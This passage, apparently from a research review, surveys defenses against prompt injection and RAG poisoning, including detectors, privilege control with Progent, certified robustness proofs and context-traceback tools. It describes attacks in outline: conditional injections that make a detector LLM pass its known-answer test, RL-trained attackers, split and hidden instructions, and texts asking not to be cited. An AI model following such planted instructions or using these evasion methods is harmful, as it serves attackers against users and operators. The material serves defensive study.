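5. The process repeats up to five times, in case the attacker planted several injections.
6. The backend LLM receives the user's instruction and whatever text remains.

The software relies on the instruction in step 1 to separate commands from useful content. When Geng and colleagues replaced that instruction with the user's question, the model attended to the passages that answered the question, so the software deleted some of them, and the score on clean HotpotQA questions fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

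The design is meant to put the attacker in a dilemma. The software deletes forceful injections because they draw a lot of attention in step 2. Weaker ones may survive, but the backend LLM is less likely to follow them.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six sets of long documents covering question answering, summarization, code completion and retrieval. With Llama 3.1 8B as the backend, the Combined Attack succeeded between 27% and 97% of the time without a defense and at most 1% with PISanitizer. PISanitizer removed less than one token from the average clean document and took about 1.8 seconds. The table gives the HotpotQA results. The optimized attack adds a string tuned to the backend LLM with GCG.

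| Defense | Score without attack | Combined Attack succeeds | Optimized attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 66% | 96% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.57 | 56% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 0.59 | 53% | 82% |
| DataFilter | 0.48 | 27% | 28% |
| PromptLocate | 0.46 | 5% | 5% |
| PISanitizer | 0.59 | 1% | 2% |

PromptLocate came closest on security, but it removed useful text and took more than ten minutes per document on average.

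Geng and colleagues also tried six attacks designed against PISanitizer, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time, but in PIArena most adaptive attacks on it succeeded. The dilemma depends on the assumption that text which controls the backend LLM will also draw attention in step 2, but step 2 uses a different instruction and often a different model. Geng and colleagues acknowledged that an injection could in principle work while drawing little attention, but said they had found such injections very hard to make. PIArena's result suggests that they are easier to find by rewording than by the methods in the PISanitizer paper.

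PISanitizer also can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 48% to 3%, but when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 tasks it harmed depended on an instruction in the data, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular account. PISanitizer doesn't stop knowledge corruption either, because the corrupted text contains no instruction to remove.

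PIShield, another defense from the group (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), trains a simple linear classifier on an LLM's internal signals to recognize text that contains an instruction. In the paper's tests, it flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks on average. SecInfer, also from the group (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), generates several answers under different system prompts and picks the one that best fits the user's task. This doesn't help when the attacker's answer fits equally well.

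### Outside tests of the detectors

Two teams outside Jia's group have tested DataSentinel, and both defeated it. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison trace the flaw to known-answer detection itself. The detection instruction and the suspect text go into the same prompt, so an attacker can write text that tells an LLM to pass the test if it is present and otherwise do the injected task. The attacker doesn't have to know the key, because the detection LLM can read it in the prompt. DataSentinel's training makes the problem worse, since a model that readily obeys injected text will also obey an injected instruction to pass the test. In the worst case, detection caught only 1.5% of the attacks, and the attacks made the backend LLM do the injected task up to 88% of the time. The team didn't need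 access to the models' parameters or an optimization program.

Liu and colleagues had already tried conditional text of this kind, and DataSentinel had caught all of it. The outsiders used the same idea but carried it out better. A defense's success against adaptive attacks written by its own designers is therefore weak evidence of security, and the same caution applies to PISanitizer's 4%.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make that argument about the whole field in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Against DataSentinel, they used reinforcement learning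 to train an attacking LLM to turn sentiment analysis into spam detection and the reverse. Its attacks evaded detection in every case, and the backend LLM did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. The example they print redefines the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it.

Four commercial or open detectors did little better. Three let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The attacking program received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker often would not have. Nasr and colleagues also assume a large computing budget, because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as a limited part of a broader defense. Jia and his co-authors give detection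 a similar role but expect it to work much better.

Neither team tested PISanitizer or PIShield. The Wisconsin argument applies less directly to PISanitizer, which measures attention instead of checking the reply. A model has to attend to a conditional instruction to follow it, and such an attack succeeded only 3% of the time in Geng's own test. Geng and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as evidence against models trained to resist injection, but they attribute DataSentinel's weakness to long documents.

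### Limiting what the agent may do

Other defenses try to prevent harm even when an attacker deceives the model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job requires. It checks every tool call an agent makes against rules about which tools the agent may use and with which inputs, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary code does the checking, so the wording of an email cannot create an exception.

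In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice, the kind of task that makes prompt injection hard to define. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list asks it to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. An LLM proposes new rules for reading email and posting to Slack, which need approval because they give the agent more permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the LLM proposes to restrict messages to that account. This change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions. One of the recent emails contains an injected command to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey it, but no rule allows it to send email, so the attack fails and the agent finishes the summary. PISanitizer might have deleted the injected command, but it might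 also have deleted Alice's list.

Progent's guarantee depends on a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, which checks whether each proposed rule change would allow any new tool call. Even if an attacker fools the LLM that writes the rules, the agent can't gain a permission without approval. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another agent benchmark, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before.

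Someone has to decide whether to approve expansions of the agent's permissions. On AgentDojo, 6% of rule changes needed approval, which is a light burden if a person is available. If the operator sets Progent to refuse every expansion, the agent in the example stops as soon as it has read the to-do list. Approving every expansion automatically makes the guarantee meaningless. A person who reviews each request has to judge whether it comes from the task or from an attacker. Detectors get this same judgment wrong, but a request for a specific permission is easier to judge than a long document.

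*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent controls only tool calls, so it does not address attacks on the text an agent writes. In the example, the rules fix who receives the Slack message but not what it says, so an injection could still falsify the summary. The paper also warns that hand-written policies are error-prone and that malicious tool results might lead the system to relax its own rules. Its assessment appears to describe an earlier version of Progent, and the approval step now addresses the last concern.

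As mentioned earlier, Jia and his collaborators object that such defenses don't suit tasks like summarization and that accurate policies are hard to write. In SecInfer, Liu and colleagues add that loose policies leave openings for attackers, while strict ones raise so many false alarms that users may give up on the system. The first objection holds, since privilege control cannot replace detection where an LLM takes no actions. The second is weaker now that Progent automates much of the policy writing and reports little loss of usefulness. False alarms are at least as serious a problem for detectors.

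The two camps overlap more than a reader of their papers might expect. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote both DataSentinel and Progent, and five people who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* also helped design CaMeL, a system similar to Progent. Geng and colleagues propose a combination in which PISanitizer finds the instructions in a document, and a security policy or a person then determines whether the agent may follow them.

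For agents, a direct comparison could settle much of the dispute. The published AgentDojo results for PISanitizer and Progent come from separate experiments, so they don't show which is better. A fair test would run a detector, a privilege system and the two together on the same agent and tasks. The attackers should know how each defense works but have had no part in building it, and they should also target the LLM that writes Progent's rules and the people who approve changes. The test would count successful attacks, completed tasks and requests for approval. If adding a detector to a privilege system didn't stop more attacks or reduce requests for approval, there would be little reason to use detectors in agents.

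For an LLM that only produces text, the question is whether any detector can withstand such attackers at a tolerable rate of false alarms. What rate is tolerable depends on how common attacks are, which nobody has measured well. If one document in a thousand contained an injection, even a detector that matched PIShield's reported averages would raise about five false alarms for every real attack. If only one in a hundred thousand did, it would raise about 500.

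## Proving limits on attacks and tracing them afterwards

Every detector misses some attacks, so operators need a fallback. Jia has worked on proving in advance that no attack below a stated size can change the output, and on context traceback, which finds the text that caused a bad output.

### Proofs for classifiers

Jia was proving security guarantees before he worked on LLMs, and he still lists provably secure machine learning among his research interests. Proofs are attractive because they also cover attacks nobody has invented yet, while a defense that passes current tests may fail against a new attack.

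An early result concerns bagging, a standard technique in which many classifiers each learn from a small random sample of the training data and then vote on the label. An attacker who corrupts a few training examples affects only the classifiers whose samples include one of them. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose there are n training examples, each classifier learns from k of them, and the attacker alters r. Leaving aside tiny rounding terms, the winning label cannot change if

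p₁ − p₂ > 2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)^k],

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up before the attack.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. If the attacker alters 100 of them and each classifier learns from a sample of 100, about 85% of the samples contain no altered image. The attacker can therefore influence just over 15% of the votes. At worst, all of those votes move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by about 31 percentage points. If "7" leads by more than that, the attacker cannot change the answer by altering any 100 images.

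In an experiment with 1,000 classifiers, the vote was correct and provably safe from 100 poisoned examples for 91.1% of MNIST test images. Three earlier methods could guarantee nothing against the same attack, even on a simpler version of the task. Jia and colleagues also proved that guaranteeing a larger number requires assumptions about how the classifiers learn. In practice the vote shares are estimates, so the guarantee holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

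Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) proved a similar result in *FCert* for few-shot classification, where the user supplies only a few labeled examples per class. A large pretrained model turns the examples and the new input into vectors. For each class, FCert measures the distance from the new input to every example, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

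Suppose a user has five photos of dogs and five of cats, and FCert drops the two smallest and two largest distances in each class, which leaves the median. A new photo lies at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the dogs and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 from the cats. The medians are 3 and 8, so the answer is "dog". An attacker then replaces two photos in each class. The most damaging attack replaces the two nearest dogs with very distant images, which raises the dog median to 5, and the two farthest cats with very close ones, which lowers the cat median to 6. The answer is still "dog". If the attacker replaced a third photo in either class, they would control that class's median and the guarantee would no longer hold.

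FCert also worked on text, where it classified newsgroup posts by topic. On the tasks tested, its guaranteed accuracy was higher than the accuracy of standard methods under one particular attack.

### How far the proofs reach

Both proofs need a fixed list of labels, because the software has to count votes or compare classes. An LLM that writes free text has no such list, and two correct answers may share hardly any words. The proofs also assume that the attacker poisons the examples but not the new input, whereas prompt injection alters the input itself.

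The need for a clean majority is harder to avoid. A RAG system that retrieves 50 passages may have one, but a hiring tool that reads a single résumé does not, because the applicant wrote all of it. An agent's actions also affect what it reads next, so one bad passage can influence every later step.

The nearest extension to RAG is RobustRAG, developed outside Jia's group by Chong Xiang and colleagues. It runs the LLM on each retrieved passage separately and then combines the results, so one planted passage can corrupt only its own contribution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that RobustRAG becomes less effective as the number of planted texts grows. This is expected, since the method relies on most retrieved passages being clean. Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer questions that require information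 from several of them.

Jia's group has experimental support for its main defenses for LLM applications, including DataSentinel and PISanitizer, but neither offers this kind of guarantee for agents. Progent's formal guarantee for agents covers which permissions an agent can gain, not whether its answers are right.

### Searching for the passage responsible

Tracing starts after the attack has worked, so it doesn't need a clean majority. The obvious method is to give the LLM each passage on its own and measure how likely it is to produce the same bad output. This is fast, but *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows that it fails when the output depends on several passages together. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone leads to the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. Removing one passage at a time fails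 when two planted passages would each be enough to cause the output, because removing either one changes almost nothing.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles both cases. The software adds the passages in a random order, records how much each one raises the probability of the output, and averages the results over many orders. But every addition requires another run of the LLM, often on a very long input. For stories averaging 18,409 words, using 20 orders took about 71 minutes per answer.

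TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages. Suppose one of 64 passages is the culprit and the operator wants a single suspect. The program splits the passages into two groups of 32, scores both, and discards the group with the lower score. It keeps halving the remaining group in this way until one passage is left. This takes six rounds and 12 scores, while scoring every passage individually would take 64. By default, the program looks for five suspects, so it keeps the five highest-scoring groups in each round and computes 38 scores. If there is only one culprit, the other four suspects are false leads.

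TracLLM takes two further steps to make the scores more accurate. First, it averages only the highest 20% of the increases. The sentence about Bob and Charlie raises the probability of the answer only if the sentence about Alice is already there, so averaging over all orders would dilute its score. Second, TracLLM runs the search with three scoring methods (each group alone, each group removed, and Shapley) and keeps each passage's highest score.

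Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on long documents with an instruction injected in five places, and on RAG systems with five PoisonedRAG texts per question. TracLLM reported five passages per trace, of which 94% to 98% were malicious in the injection tests and 78% to 89% in the RAG tests. A trace took six to 11 minutes for the long documents and about two minutes for RAG. In a separate test with three injections, removing the passages TracLLM reported cut the attack's success rate from 77–96% to at most 3%.

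On the injection tests, however, scoring each passage alone was almost exactly as accurate as TracLLM and took about five seconds. TracLLM's extra computation helps in harder cases. When two planted texts had to work together, it found 95% of the injected texts and 91% of the false ones, compared with 14% and 36% for scoring passages alone. It also did better when the attacker planted only one text, which is probably more realistic.

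Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley scoring must identify the texts responsible for an output if the output appears exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. They conclude that an attacker will struggle to plant text that is effective and also escapes tracing. Neither condition may hold in a RAG system, where correct passages compete with false ones and the output may depend on how many of each the model sees. The proof also uses exact Shapley values, while TracLLM estimates them from a sample of orderings.

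Tracing can also find errors that involve no attacker. Google's AI Overviews once advised a user whose cheese slid off the pizza to add glue to the sauce, based on a joke on Reddit. Wang and colleagues collected 303 comments from the discussion and used TracLLM to find the one most responsible for Google's answer. It correctly identified the joke. There was no reason for a security filter to block that comment, since it contains no hidden command and its author presumably never meant it for a search engine. This is a single case, but it shows why an operator might want a tracing tool even if attacks turn out to be rare.

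### Using attention instead

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the group's next method, avoids most of the repeated runs. It gives an open model the instruction, the passages and the finished output, then reads the attention weights between the output and each passage. PISanitizer uses the same kind of signal before the LLM answers.

Raw attention is a poor guide for two reasons. First, most of the attention within a passage falls on a few tokens, often punctuation, so an average over the whole passage is mostly noise. AttnTrace averages only the five tokens with the most attention. Second, several planted passages with the same aim have to share the model's attention. If the model processes m important tokens identically, none can receive more than 1/m of it. AttnTrace therefore draws a random 40% of the passages, scores them, repeats this 30 times and averages the results.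 If the attacker planted five passages, a typical draw contains two, so the maximum share each can receive rises from a fifth to a half.

On HotpotQA, AttnTrace correctly identified 95% of the planted texts in eight seconds, while TracLLM identified 80% in 135 seconds. AttnTrace can also trace the output of a closed model by using an open one as a stand-in. With Llama 3.1 8B as the stand-in, removing five suspect texts cut the success rate of injections against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. In an 18,350-word research paper with a hidden instruction to write a favorable review, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage containing the instruction first. It also traced poisoned memories in an agent that handles health records, and removing them cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 3%.

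Wang and colleagues tried to defeat AttnTrace by optimizing planted text to control the output while drawing little of the model's attention. The attacks still worked, but AttnTrace found every successful one. This is only modest reassurance, because PISanitizer also withstood its designers' own attacks and later failed against adaptive ones. AttnTrace has an advantage over PISanitizer because it measures attention on the actual task and output, though the advantage is smaller when a stand-in model does the tracing.

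### Tracing poison to the database

TracLLM and AttnTrace examine only the passages the LLM received. If an attacker planted eight texts and the system retrieved five, the other three remain in the database, and the system may retrieve them for a later query.

RAGForensics, from the team that later ran the large benchmark of poisoning attacks, traces a wrong answer back to the passages that caused it. A user reports the question and the wrong answer. The system retrieves the top passages for that question and asks an LLM whether each one led to the answer. It removes the passages the LLM flags and searches again, until it has found a full set of clean ones. In the example, the first search would expose five planted texts and the second the other three. The operator doesn't need access to the parameters of the retriever or the LLM.

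Zhang and colleagues also report that RAGForensics can distinguish poisoning from wrong answers caused by the LLM's own faulty knowledge. TracLLM always flags some passages, even if none is responsible for the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest checking how likely the LLM is to give the same answer without any passages, but leave that to future work.

The AttnTrace paper compares these methods on the same data and includes RAGOrigin, a later system from largely the same team as RAGForensics. Each pair of figures gives precision (the share of reported passages that were malicious) and then recall (the share of malicious passages that the method reported). In the split attack, the attacker scatters one instruction across four places.

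| Method | Prompt injection (MuSiQue) | Time | PoisonedRAG (HotpotQA) | Time | Split attack (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 94% / 77% | 4 s | 77% / 77% | 2 s | – |
| TracLLM | 94% / 77% | 404 s | 80% / 80% | 135 s | – |
| RAGForensics | 53% / 42% | 372 s | 98% / 98% | 172 s | 11% / 12% |
| RAGOrigin | 99% / 81% | 9 s | 97% / 97% | 4 s | 33% / 37% |
| AttnTrace | 99% / 81% | 22 s | 95% / 95% | 8 s | 78% / 87% |

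For ordinary attacks on RAG, the outside methods are at least as accurate as AttnTrace, and RAGOrigin is faster. AttnTrace is clearly better only on the split attack, which seldom works today, although attackers may improve it. Current models mostly resisted this attack, so Wang and colleagues had to remove the user's instruction to test it.

RAGForensics may be vulnerable because it uses an LLM to judge text the attacker wrote. In the TracLLM experiments, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which passages had led Llama 3.1 8B to its wrong answers on Natural Questions. GPT-4o correctly cited 88% of the false passages, but only 50% when each passage included a request not to cite it. RAGForensics uses a different prompt, and Zhang and colleagues report that it withstood two attacks they designed against it.

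### When nobody notices

All of these methods depend on someone noticing that an output is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that users, developers, fact-checking systems or detectors could do this. Users can spot an absurd answer, such as putting glue on pizza, but they are less likely to spot a plausible false one, because people usually ask a question when they don't know the answer. In the résumé example, only the applicant who planted the "yes" knows that it is false.

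Tracing also comes too late to prevent the first harm. It can't recall an email that an agent has already sent. Removing the planted text may protect the next user, but this requires the operator to have kept the passages used to generate each answer.

AttnTrace can partly address both problems. The operator can trace every answer before releasing it and give only the most influential passages to a detector. In a test on long texts, DataSentinel alone flagged every clean document. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged at most 6% of clean documents and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on the type. The trace usually takes 10 to 20 seconds, which may be acceptable for a report on a long document but is too slow for an agent that makes many decisions in a row. This approach also does not help against false statements that contain no instruction.

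### Finding who generated a text

Context traceback identifies a passage but not the person behind it. In his seminar abstract, Jia describes a watermark that identifies the user who generated a text with an LLM. Such a watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which the provider can later read with a secret key. The pattern can encode a different number for each account, and twenty bits would be enough for about a million accounts.

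The seminar probably referred to *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, a 2025 paper that Jia co-wrote. Later work cites it, including *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026). Judging by its title, the 2025 paper offers a provable guarantee for free text, but the guarantee is about recovering the watermark and would not stop a planted passage from misleading an LLM.

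Combined with tracing, a watermark could in principle lead from a false answer to the planted passage and then to the account that produced it. GPT-4 wrote the planted passages in PoisonedRAG, for instance. But Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PURA*, argue that existing watermarks of this type still can't reliably carry a long message and survive editing without changing how the model writes. They show that their own method's chance of misreading each bit falls exponentially as the text gets longer, provided the editing stays within a limit. Planted passages are harder to trace this way because they are often only a few sentences long. An attacker can also avoid the watermark by writing the passage by hand or using an open model that doesn't add one.
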